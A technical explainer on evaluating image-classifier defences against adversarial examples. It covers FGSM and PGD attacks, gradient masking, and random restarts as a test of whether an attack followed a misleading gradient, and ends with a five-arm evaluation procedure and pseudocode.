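# Random restarts as a test of whether an adversarial attack followed a misleading gradient

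## What a failed attack does and does not show

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The standard case is a photograph that an image classifier puts in the wrong category because of pixel changes too faint for a person to notice. Researchers usually test a defence against such inputs by attacking it and counting the inputs on which the attack fails. However, an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defence. Random restarts are an easy way to check for this. The tester runs the same attack again from random points near the original input and sees whether it still fails on the inputs where it failed before.

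Defence papers have a poor record on this point. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide for people who test defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) complain that most proposed defences are soon shown to have been evaluated incorrectly or incompletely. The guide replaced a web page, *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, in which Carlini (2018) reports that over half of the defence papers at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, had claimed significantly better results than their defences delivered.

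### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. In this literature, the attacker usually aims to make the model output any wrong label. The strictest assumption about knowledge is "white-box" access, in which the attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters, and so can compute how the model's output responds to each pixel. Random restarts belong to this setting because the attacks they repeat need that information.

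An attacker's capabilities are defined by a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make. For images, researchers usually measure this change with the ℓ∞ norm ("l-infinity"), the largest change to any single pixel value. An ℓ∞ budget of ε lets the attacker alter every pixel value at once, as long as none changes by more than ε. The permitted inputs form a box around the original image, with sides of length 2ε, called the ℓ∞ ball.

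Carlini describes ε = 8/255 as a frequent choice for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and programs divide by 255 to bring the values between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore allows each stored value to move up or down by as much as 8, so a value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108.

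Carlini and colleagues concede that limiting an attacker to small pixel changes does not match real threats very well, since a real adversary might rotate the image or do something else entirely. They defend the limit because it is precise, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too.

### Attacking as a search for high loss

Inside the box, the attacker looks for the point where the model does worst. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

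$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations that the threat model allows. For an ℓ∞ budget, $\mathcal{S}$ contains every $\delta$ whose components all lie between −ε and +ε.

Loss is a close but imperfect guide to whether the model's label is wrong. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. With ten categories, a loss above ln 10 (about 2.30) means that the correct label has a probability below one tenth, so some other label must have a higher one. A loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) means that the correct label has a probability above one half, so the model chooses it. Between those values, the result depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other labels.

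An attacker cannot try every allowed input. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, and at a limit of 8/255 each value can take up to 17 levels, so there are roughly 10^3,780 candidate images. Random sampling also works poorly when the bad inputs are rare. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. So attackers follow the gradient, written $\nabla_x L$, which lists how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases.

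The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient once:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x^{\text{adv}}$ is the candidate adversarial example, and "sign" replaces each component of the gradient by +1 or −1 (or 0, if the component is exactly zero). Every pixel value with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by the full budget, in the direction that raises the loss at $x$. The formula treats the loss as a linear function of the input. If it were linear, each pixel would contribute its change times its gradient component, so the attacker would do best to push every pixel as far as the budget permits, in the direction of its gradient's sign. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) describes the method as a linearisation of the attacker's problem and credits it to a 2014 paper by Goodfellow,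 Shlens and Szegedy. Where the loss bends sharply inside the box, the linear approximation is wrong and the step can land on an input that doesn't fool the model. Carlini adds that the method's inventors wanted to demonstrate how linear neural networks are and never meant it as a strong test of robustness.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and looks at the gradient again after each:

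$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The superscript $t$ counts the steps, so $x^t$ is the current point, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The symbol $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ stands for projection, which returns any step that leaves the box to the nearest point inside it. With an ℓ∞ budget, projection is clipping. If the budget is 8 and the steps have carried a pixel value from 100 to 110, the attack sets it back to 108. (Implementations also keep every value between 0 and 255, so the result is still an image.) The attack climbs the loss, but it is called "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. Mądry and colleagues print the formula with the gradient at $x$, which would repeat the same direction at every step; the method needs the gradient at $x^t$, as above.

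The formula does not specify $x^0$, the point where the attack starts. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, two runs from the same $x^0$ with the same settings end in the same place.

### Why the result is only an upper bound

The usual summary of such a test is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. The true value would be the share for which no point in the box fools the model. An attack measures something else, the share for which it found no such point. The two differ by the inputs that the attack missed:

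$$\text{measured robust accuracy} = \text{true robust accuracy} + \text{share of vulnerable inputs that the attack missed}$$

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because the attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Suppose an attack breaks 450 of 1,000 test images. Anyone can confirm those 450 errors by running the altered images through the model. The attack's failure on the other 550 doesn't prove that the model is robust on them, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 55%. Mądry and colleagues report 46% for their CIFAR-10 network under their strongest attacks, which is also an upper bound that a better attack could lower.

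A lower bound on robustness requires a proof that no adversarial example exists in the box. Such proofs exist for some networks, mostly those designed with proof in mind, but Carlini and colleagues note that verifying even modestly sized networks is often computationally intractable. For most defences the only evidence is failed attacks, and its value depends on how good the search was.

Tramèr and colleagues put the ambiguity in two lines. They were studying adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples generated during training, in the version that generates them with a single gradient step. Training of this kind rewards a low loss at the point $x^{\text{adv}}$ that the attack produces, and a model can achieve that in two quite different ways:

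$$L(\theta, x^{\text{adv}}, y) \approx \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx 0$$

$$L(\theta, x^{\text{adv}}, y) \ll \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

In the upper line, the attack came close to the worst point in the box and the model still did well there, so the model is robust. In the lower line, the worst point is far worse than anything the attack reached. Someone who has run only this attack sees just the left-hand side, which can be equally small in both cases, so they cannot tell the two apart.

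### Gradient masking

An attack may search poorly because the tester gave it too few steps or made a mistake in its code. Carlini and colleagues say that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error of this sort. The model can also cause a poor search through gradient masking, which means that its gradients do not lead the attack to adversarial examples that exist.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Their example was replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image and has no gradient for an attacker to follow. They argued that such defences do not remove the adversarial examples. An attacker can still query the model for labels, train a substitute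 network to imitate it, compute adversarial examples from the substitute's gradients, and try those on the original.

One of their experiments shows how far a direct attack can mislead. They trained a model on adversarial examples with a perturbation size of 0.15 and then attacked it with perturbations of size 0.3. Examples that they computed from the model's own gradients succeeded 10.12% of the time. Examples from a substitute succeeded 38.54% of the time, against the same model and with the same perturbation size. The attacker with full knowledge of the model did much worse than the one who had to work from an imitation, which makes sense only if the model's own gradients were a bad guide. When they trained with perturbations of 0.3 instead, the two rates were 0.91% and 1.31%, so the large gap is not an inevitable product of adversarial training. (Nor do those low rates prove the model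 robust, for the reason given above.)

Later papers widened the term "gradient masking". *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), a survey, explains masking through gradients close to zero. Its example is defensive distillation, which smooths a network's output by training it on another network's class probabilities. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) includes any defence that makes the gradient useless, even unintentionally, such as by making it too noisy or pointing it in the wrong direction. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reserve the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design necessarily causes masking, as opposed to models that learn it in training.

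Whether restarts help depends on the type of gradient masking. A gradient that points the wrong way near the original image may point the right way elsewhere in the box, so a new starting point can make the attack succeed. If the gradient is zero everywhere, no starting point helps. A tester who sees an attack fail does not know which case applies, or whether there is any masking at all. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) notes that designing a stronger attack takes time, and that if it also fails, the right attack may be one that nobody has found yet. With random restarts, a tester can use the existing attack to check something narrower, which is whether the measured robustness holds when the search starts somewhere else.

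### Random start and random restarts

A zero start sets the attack's starting point $x^0$ to the unmodified input $x$. A random start sets it to a randomly drawn point inside the allowed region. With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker usually draws a separate number between −ε and +ε for each pixel value and adds it to that value. A restart is one complete run of the attack from a new random start. With several restarts, an input counts as broken if any run succeeds.

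Researchers use the term "PGD" inconsistently. Carlini and colleagues treat the initial random step as the only real difference between PGD and an older attack, the basic iterative method, while other authors say "PGD" whatever the start. It is clearer to use "PGD" for the update rule and state the start separately. Carlini and colleagues also recommend, in a single paragraph of their guide, a random offset and several starting points. This is reasonable practical advice, but it combines two comparisons that address different questions.

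Running the same attack once from the original input and once from a random point shows whether the original input is a bad place to start. Robust accuracy can rise or fall with the random start, because a random point may be a better start for some images and a worse one for others. A large fall suggests that the gradients around the original input were misleading the attack.

Comparing one random start with many shows how much the outcome depends on the random starting point. If the single run is one of the many, robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same, because an input counts as broken once any run succeeds on it. A large fall means that some runs end at a poor local maximum, where the loss is higher than at all nearby points but may be lower than elsewhere in the box, while runs from other starts succeed.

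Suppose an attack starting at the original input leaves 600 of 1,000 images unbroken, and one with twenty random restarts leaves 340. The two attacks differ in both where they start and how many attempts they make. If a single random start leaves 350 images unbroken, then starting at the original input was the main problem and the other nineteen runs added almost nothing. If a single random start leaves 590, then moving away from the original input hardly helped and most of the drop came from repeated attempts. A report that gives only the 600 and the 340 doesn't let readers distinguish these cases.

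On some models, extra restarts add very little. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 images, on networks with and without adversarial training. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, so a single run gave nearly as good an estimate of the loss PGD could reach as all 100,000 did. They acknowledged that isolated points of much higher loss might exist in parts of the box that no run reached.

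## Why the starting point can mislead an attack

A gradient describes the loss only near the point where the attacker computes it. An attack with a zero start therefore picks its first direction from the slope at the original image. This works well enough on many models, but it fails if the loss bends sharply close to the image, if the gradient there is zero, or if the climb ends at a poor local maximum. A random start can help in each case, but for different reasons, and a random start that solves one problem may not solve another.

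### Sharp curvature near the image

Suppose the loss rises to the right across almost the whole box but rises to the left in a narrow stretch around the original image. An attacker who measures the slope at the original image will go left.

An example with a single pixel shows what follows. Let $d$ be the change to that pixel and let the budget be 1, so that $d$ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The loss is

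$$L(d) = \begin{cases} d + 0.2 & \text{if } d < -0.1 \\ -d & \text{if } -0.1 \le d \le 0.1 \\ d - 0.2 & \text{if } d > 0.1 \end{cases}$$

and the attack succeeds where the loss exceeds 0.5, which means at any $d$ above 0.7. (A real cross-entropy loss is never negative. The example puts the loss at zero for the original image to keep the numbers simple, and adding a constant would not change any gradient.)

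FGSM starts at $d = 0$, where the slope is −1, and moves the full budget left. It ends at $d = -1$ with a loss of −0.8, the lowest value in the box.

PGD with small steps does little better. With a step size of 0.04, it goes from 0 to −0.04, −0.08 and −0.12. The slope at −0.12 is +1, so the next step takes it back to −0.08, and it then alternates between those two points. The loss never gets above 0.1, however many steps the tester allows. Larger steps don't help. With any step size between 0.1 and 1, the attack jumps left from zero to a point where the slope is positive, jumps back to zero and repeats.

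The attack can instead start at a random point, with every value of $d$ between −1 and 1 equally likely. From any start above 0.1, small steps lead up to $d = 1$, where the loss is 0.8 and the attack succeeds. From any other start, they lead to the small peak at −0.1. The successful starts cover 0.9 of the range's total length of 2, so one random start succeeds with probability 0.45. Five independent restarts all fail with probability 0.55⁵, or about 0.05, so at least one succeeds with probability about 0.95.

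Most of that success comes from the gradient and the rest from luck. A random guess with no gradient steps would land above 0.7 with probability 0.15, so at least one of five such guesses would succeed about 56% of the time.

The slope points right over 90% of the box, yet a single random start succeeds with probability only 0.45. Runs that begin on the far left move right at first, then stop at the small peak near the original image. The narrow stretch of bad slope therefore misdirects attacks that start inside it and blocks attacks that come from the left. The blocking happens partly because the example has only one dimension. An attack on a real image can move in thousands of directions and may find a way around such an obstacle, so 0.45 is not a typical figure for real models.

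Researchers have seen this kind of curvature in real networks, mostly in those trained on one-step adversarial examples. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples and attacked it with both FGSM and PGD. After 4,000 training iterations, the two attacks reached a similar average loss at a budget of 8/255. After 60,000, PGD reached a much higher loss than FGSM, and a plot of the loss around an image showed a sharp bend that the early plot did not have. When they trained the same type of network on PGD examples, the gap stayed small and the bend did not appear.

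They also plotted the average loss against the size of the FGSM perturbation. The loss rose steadily with perturbation size for the network trained on PGD examples, but not for the one trained on FGSM examples. Similarly, in the one-pixel example, the loss rises to 0.1 and then falls to −0.8 as we move left from the original image. *Make Some Noise* (2022) attributes the failure of FGSM on networks trained with FGSM examples to local maxima very close to the original image, and treats the random step as a way to escape them.

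A random start helps here if it lands outside the misleading stretch, where the slope reflects the wider shape of the loss. Not every version of PGD starts far enough away. In *Torchattacks*, a guide to a software library of attacks, Kim (2020) draws PGD's start from the whole box, as is usual. Vivek and Babu draw it uniformly between minus one and plus one step size. In the one-pixel example, with a step size of 0.04, every start in this narrower range falls inside the misleading stretch and every restart fails, although the attack is still PGD with a random start.

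### A zero gradient at the image

If the gradient at the original image is exactly zero, the sign of every component is also zero, and neither FGSM nor PGD moves. PGD could run for a thousand steps and return the original image. If this happened for every image, the measured robust accuracy would equal the accuracy on unmodified images, which would suggest that the attack had failed.

One way to get a zero gradient is to choose a loss that compares the model's output on the perturbed image with its output on the original. Such a loss is useful when there are no labels. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) describes a training method that learns partly from unlabelled data, and so looks for the perturbation $r$ that changes the model's output most:

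$$D(r) = D\big[\,p(y \mid x),\; p(y \mid x + r)\,\big]$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the labels for input $x$, and $D$ measures how much two such lists differ. At $r = 0$ the two lists are identical, so $D$ is zero, its lowest possible value. A smooth function has zero gradient at its minimum, so the gradient at $r = 0$ is zero for every model and every image, whether or not the model is robust.

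A very small displacement is enough to fix it. Close to the original image, the difference is approximately quadratic:

$$D(r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\top} H r, \qquad \nabla_r D(r) \approx H r$$

The matrix $H$ of second derivatives of $D$ describes how sharply $D$ curves in each direction. At a small random displacement $r$, the gradient is $Hr$, which is generally not zero and tends to point towards the directions in which the output changes fastest. *Virtual Adversarial Training* uses this by drawing a random direction, moving 10⁻⁶ along it, and computing the gradient there. One such computation was enough for good results in its experiments.

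The same obstacle arises in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduces TRADES, a form of adversarial training that uses PGD to look for the perturbed image whose output differs most from the output on the original. Before the first PGD step, TRADES adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. This noise is much smaller than the budget of 0.031 and the step size of 0.007 used in the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments. It is enough because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient produces as long a step as a large one.

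The noise also affects the attack's direction. Reversing the sign of $r$ reverses the sign of $Hr$, so opposite noise sends the first step in the opposite direction. If $D$ has only one dimension and the adversarial examples lie on one side, about half of all runs will go the wrong way. In that case, it is worth repeating the attack with fresh noise, even though all the starts lie very close together.

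Noise this small would rarely help against the sharp curvature described above. The TRADES noise is about 3% of the CIFAR-10 budget. In the one-pixel example, noise of that relative size would almost always put the starting point between −0.1 and 0.1, where the slope points the wrong way. Readers told that an attack "used a random start" therefore need to know how far the start could be from the original image.

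Saturated outputs can also produce a zero gradient, or one close to zero. A classifier's last layer gives each label a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the score of label $k$ and $p_k$ its probability, the cross-entropy loss changes with the scores as follows:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{if } k \text{ is the correct label} \\ p_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

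As the probability of the correct label approaches 1, all these derivatives approach zero, and the gradient with respect to the pixels shrinks with them. In their survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) call gradients that converge to zero "vanishing gradients" and count them as a kind of obfuscated gradient.

An attack that uses only the signs of the gradient can work with a small gradient, but rounding can make those signs wrong. Suppose there are ten labels and the correct one scores 20 higher than each of the others. In 32-bit arithmetic its probability rounds to exactly 1, so its term drops out of the gradient. The other terms remain, at about 2 × 10⁻⁹ each, but the signs of this incomplete gradient may be wrong. With a lead of a little over 100, the other probabilities round to zero, so the whole gradient is zero and the attack cannot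 move.

A random start helps with saturation only if the model is less certain elsewhere in the box. Otherwise the tester has to change the loss function. With the loss in TRADES, by contrast, the gradient is zero at one known point, so any displacement solves the problem.

### Climbs that end at a poor local maximum

An attack can have an accurate gradient at every step and still fail because it climbs to a nearby local maximum that is too low to fool the model. Hill-climbing methods in general have this weakness. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022), which breaks attacks into interchangeable parts, describes random restarts as a general remedy that also helps k-means, a method for sorting data into clusters. It notes that an attacker could add a random perturbation at every iteration, whereas PGD adds one only at the start.

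An end point's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the attack reaches it. In the one-pixel example, the basin of the successful end point runs from 0.1 to 1. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) states that PGD succeeds if and only if it starts in the basin of some adversarial example. The per-restart success probability, $p$, is the chance that one random start succeeds on a given image. It therefore equals the share of the allowed region that the basins of adversarial examples fill, which is 0.45 in the example. This probability depends on the attack as well as the model, because a different step size or number of steps can change where a run ends.

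The same paper could measure how often PGD misses adversarial examples because it used a solver that can determine whether an image has one. On one MNIST network with a budget of 0.1, the solver showed that the network got 4.38% of test images wrong under the worst allowed perturbation. PGD found 4.11%, so it missed about one in sixteen of the images that an ideal attack would have broken.

For four MNIST networks, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* sorted the vulnerable images by the smallest perturbation that would fool the network and checked how often PGD succeeded from a single random start. PGD nearly always succeeded on images that a small perturbation could break, but its success rate fell steeply for images that needed almost the whole budget. The paper suggests that adversarial examples near the edge of the box take up little room, so their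 basins are likely to be small too. It adds that someone could exploit this by training a network whose adversarial examples mostly lie close to the edge, which would look robust to PGD but still be vulnerable.

That explanation describes a tendency, and one can construct exceptions. A small target can have a large basin if the surrounding slope leads toward it. If the attack in the one-pixel example needed a loss above 0.75 instead of 0.5, it would succeed only at $d$ above 0.95, a much smaller target. The chance of success from a random start would still be 0.45, since every run that begins above 0.1 climbs to 1.

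With more than two labels, a run can also head towards the wrong incorrect label. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) illustrates this with a diagram in which the initial gradient leads PGD towards an incorrect label that it cannot reach within the budget, even though the box contains an adversarial example with a different incorrect label. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct label, so it doesn't distinguish between the incorrect ones. The attack starts in whichever direction lowers that probability fastest.

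Restarts matter when the loss has local maxima of different heights and some are too low to change the label. Even a small difference in height can be enough, if the label changes at a loss between the lowest and highest maxima. Having several local maxima does not necessarily make restarts worthwhile. Mądry and colleagues found many in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, spread far apart in the box with lower loss along the lines between them, yet 100,000 restarts all reached nearly the same loss.

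A random start may put the attack in a better basin, but it does not guarantee an improvement the way moving away from a known bad point does. If the good basins are small, the tester may need many draws from the box to land in one. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) presents an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation. It reports that most attacks gain from restarts, especially against models trained for robustness, and attributes this to wider exploration. Once its own attack has found an adversarial example, later runs start at half that example's distance from the original image, rather than anywhere in the box, because the aim is to find a closer one.

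### How one-step training can produce a misleading gradient

Nobody has to design a misleading gradient. Tramèr and colleagues showed that adversarial training with a one-step attack can produce one by itself.

The attack uses the model's own gradient, so the model's parameters help determine which perturbed image it produces. Training can therefore change the gradient until the attack produces only weak perturbations. The loss is then low on the attack's own examples but much higher elsewhere in the box. The one-pixel example suggests that a small change is enough. Reversing the slope over a tenth of the box makes FGSM land on the point with the lowest loss, while the high loss on the right stays where it was. Tramèr and colleagues call such a model a degenerate minimum of the training problem and compare it to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way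 its designers did not intend.

They distinguish this from ordinary overfitting, in which the model adapts to the perturbations it saw in training. If overfitting were the only effect, perturbations computed from the trained model should still work well on other models. But adversarial training also made the attack itself weaker. One-step examples from an ordinary Inception v3, an image classifier, produced an error rate of 39.2% on a different network, Inception v4, while those from an adversarially trained Inception v3 produced 31.1%.

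The main experiments used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. One of the two defended models was an Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained in earlier work. The other was an Inception ResNet v2, a larger network, which Tramèr and colleagues trained in the same way. The training attack was a variant of FGSM called Step-LL, for "least likely". FGSM raises the loss for the correct label, while Step-LL lowers the loss for the label that the model considers least likely, $y_{\text{LL}}$:

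$$x^{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{\text{LL}})\big)$$

The budget in the tests was 16/256, about twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

Tramèr and colleagues first tested how well Step-LL raised the loss. On 1,000 random test images, they compared the loss after Step-LL with the loss after a many-step attack, which stood in for the unknown maximum. Step-LL reached 19% of the many-step attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained one. For Inception ResNet v2, the share fell from 17% to 8%. (The paper describes Step-LL as getting "within 19%" of the optimum, but it treats the fall to 7% as a deterioration, which makes sense only if the figures are shares of the many-step attack's loss.)

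They then measured the cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average was 0.13 for the ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. If both attacks changed every pixel value by the full budget, a similarity of 0.13 would mean that they moved 56.5% of the values in the same direction, and 0.02 would mean 51%, compared with an average of 50% for directions chosen at random.

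A one-step attack can also fail because the loss is flat around the image, as happens with saturated outputs. Tramèr and colleagues ruled this out by measuring the gradient. Its average norm was 0.17 on the adversarially trained Inception v3 and 0.10 on the ordinary one, so adversarial training had made the loss near the images steeper. The gradient was large but pointed in a poor direction. Consistent with this, plots of the loss around individual images show strong curvature close to the image and a different overall slope further out.

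### A random step before the gradient

To get past the curvature, Tramèr and colleagues added a random step to the one-step attack. They call the result R+FGSM:

$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha) \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

$\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ denotes an independent normal draw for each pixel value. The attack keeps only the sign of each draw, so the first line moves each value up or down by $\alpha$ with equal probability. The second line computes the gradient at the new point and uses the rest of the budget for a step in its direction. The two steps add up to at most ε, so the result stays inside the box without projection. Like FGSM, the attack needs only one gradient computation.

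In the ImageNet tests, Tramèr and colleagues set the size of the random step, $\alpha$, to half the budget ε. If a pixel value's random sign matches its gradient sign, the value moves by the full ε; otherwise, the second step cancels the first. If the random signs are unrelated to the gradient signs, about half of the pixel values end up unchanged, so the attack would be clearly weaker than FGSM on a perfectly linear loss.

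On the one-pixel loss, FGSM never succeeds, but an attack that takes a random step first succeeds half the time. The random step leads to 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. From 0.5, the gradient step reaches 1 and the attack succeeds. From −0.5, the gradient also points right, but the remaining budget takes the attack only as far as 0, so it fails.

For ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues combined the random step with Step-LL to make R+Step-LL. They compared it with plain Step-LL and with an attack that takes two gradient steps without a random step. Each attack had the same total budget and ran on 10,000 random test images. The table gives the percentage of images for which the model's top-ranked label was wrong.

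| Model | One gradient step | Random step, then one gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |
| Inception v3, undefended | 69.6 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| Inception v4, undefended | 60.2 | 70.5 | 78.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 50.7 | 56.3 | 69.9 |

The adversarially trained Inception v3 mislabels 22.0% of unmodified test images, and the plain one-step attack hardly seemed to raise that rate. Taking a random step first raised it to 64.8%, even though the gradient step was only half as long.

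The comparison with an attack that takes two gradient steps is more striking. Both attacks follow a gradient in their second step, but the first step follows the gradient at the original image in one attack and a random direction in the other. The attack with the random first step did better, by 64.8% to 58.3%. This is why Tramèr and colleagues describe the model's local gradients as "worse than random directions" for finding adversarial examples.

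Their other defended model does not support such a strong statement. On the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, two gradient steps produced an error rate of 41.6%, while a random step followed by one gradient step produced 37.5%, so the gradient at the original image gave a better first step than a random one. It may still have been a poor guide, since adding the random step raised the error rate well above the 21.4% produced by a single gradient step alone. With 10,000 images, these differences are too large to be sampling error, but each result comes from only one trained network, and another training run might give a different result.

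The random step also strengthened the attack on all three undefended models, by between 5.6 and 10.4 percentage points. These models had not been trained against one-step attacks, so their training gave them no incentive to mask their gradients. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the loss is generally less smooth near the data. A higher error rate after a random step therefore does not by itself prove gradient masking. The size of the increase is more informative, and it was 38.2 points for the defended Inception v3 and 16.1 for the defended Inception ResNet v2. For the defended Inception v3, there is also separate evidence of masking. One-step examples computed on the undefended Inception v4 produced an error rate of 36.3% on it, against 26.6% for examples computed from its own gradients.

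Results on MNIST were similar, with one exception. Tramèr and colleagues adversarially trained networks of several designs with FGSM and then attacked them with FGSM and R+FGSM. For most designs, the random step raised the error rate substantially, for instance from 3.7% to 17.1% and from 25.5% to 47.5%. For one network it did not, and the error rate was 11.6% with FGSM and 11.1% with R+FGSM. That network used input dropout, which ignores a random selection of pixels at each training step. When they retrained the same design without input dropout, the error rate fell to 4.3% with FGSM but rose to 40.6% with R+FGSM. They think the dropout varied the training perturbations enough to prevent the misleading gradient.

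Training on R+FGSM examples gave little protection against PGD. Tramèr and colleagues instead proposed ensemble adversarial training, in which some of the training perturbations come from other, fixed models, so the model in training cannot weaken them by changing its own gradient. On Inception v3 networks trained this way, two gradient steps again worked better than a random step followed by one, and they took this as evidence that the gradients had become meaningful. The networks were no more robust to either attack than the earlier defended Inception v3. Under plain Step-LL, however, one of them had an error rate of 43.3%, against 26.6% for the earlier model, so a tester who used only that attack would have preferred the network with the misleading gradient.

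## Running the test step by step

Twenty random restarts change the starting point and repeat the attempt, but they also take twenty times as many gradient steps as a single run, and each new starting point might fool the model by chance. The procedure below separates these effects by running five versions of the attack on the same images.

### Tuning the attack first

An attack with poor settings can look the same as one with a poor starting point, so the tester should choose the step size and number of steps before comparing starts. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) searched a grid of both settings before adding restarts. With a single run per image, the robust accuracy of one defended MNIST network was 70.6% under an attack with 40 small steps and 39.0% under one with 200 much larger steps. If they had changed the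 settings and added restarts together, they would have attributed that drop to the restarts.

Poor settings can reverse the comparison between starts. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-examines published defences, notes that in one defence's original evaluation, attacks from the unmodified image unexpectedly tended to beat attacks from a random point. The paper suggests that the attacks had probably not converged, because they took only ten steps of size ε/10.

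Arithmetic supports this suspicion, since ten such steps are just enough to move a pixel value from its original level to the edge of the box. A random start may put the value at the opposite edge, 2ε away, so that it needs twenty steps. If the loss were linear, the attack from the original image would reach the best corner of the box, while the attack from a random point would leave about half the pixel values short of that corner and raise the loss by only about 75% as much. The number of steps times the step size should therefore be at least 2ε, and preferably well above it.

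Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 8/255 to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of one pixel level each. They recommend plotting success against the number of steps for a few inputs, then doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack finds more adversarial examples. They also suggest running the attack with a very large limit. If each pixel value may change by half the full range, every image can become the same solid grey, so no model can do better than guessing. If the model's accuracy under attack is higher than that, the attack is missing adversarial examples that must exist.

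Tuning works best with both zero and random starts. On the one-pixel loss, an attack from the original image (a zero start) fails at every step size up to the full budget, so tuning with zero starts alone would show no difference between good and bad settings.

### Five versions of the attack

Let *n* be the number of gradient steps in one run, *R* the number of restarts and *M* the number of random guesses.

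| Arm | Starting point | Gradient steps per image |
|---|---|---|
| A | The original image | *n* |
| B | One random point | *n* |
| C | *R* random points | *R* × *n*, in *R* separate runs |
| D | The original image | *R* × *n*, in one long run |
| E | *M* random points | None |

Comparing A with B shows the effect of moving the starting point, and comparing B with C shows the effect of repetition. Arm D takes as many gradient steps as C, so it shows whether a longer run would have done as well as the restarts. Arm E shows what guessing alone can find.

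In pseudocode, with `eps` for the budget and `alpha` for the step size:

```
limit(z, x):
    z = clip(z, x - eps, x + eps)      # stay within the budget
    return clip(z, 0, 1)               # stay a valid image

run(x, y, start, steps):
    z = limit(start, x)
    fooled = (label(z) != y)
    repeat steps times:
        z = limit(z + alpha * sign(gradient(z, y)), x)
        fooled = fooled or (label(z) != y)
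    return fooled, loss(z, y)

for each image x with correct label y:
    A = run(x, y, x, n)
    for r = 1 to R:
        C[r] = run(x, y, x + uniform(-eps, eps), n)
    B = C[1]
    D = run(x, y, x, R * n)
    E = does any of M points limit(x + uniform(-eps, eps), x)
        fool the model?
    save A, B, C[1..R], D, E
```

The code counts a run as successful if any point along the way fools the model, even if the last one does not. The same rule has to apply in every arm. Otherwise a long run could reach an adversarial example, move away from it and be counted as a failure, which would make D look weaker than it is.

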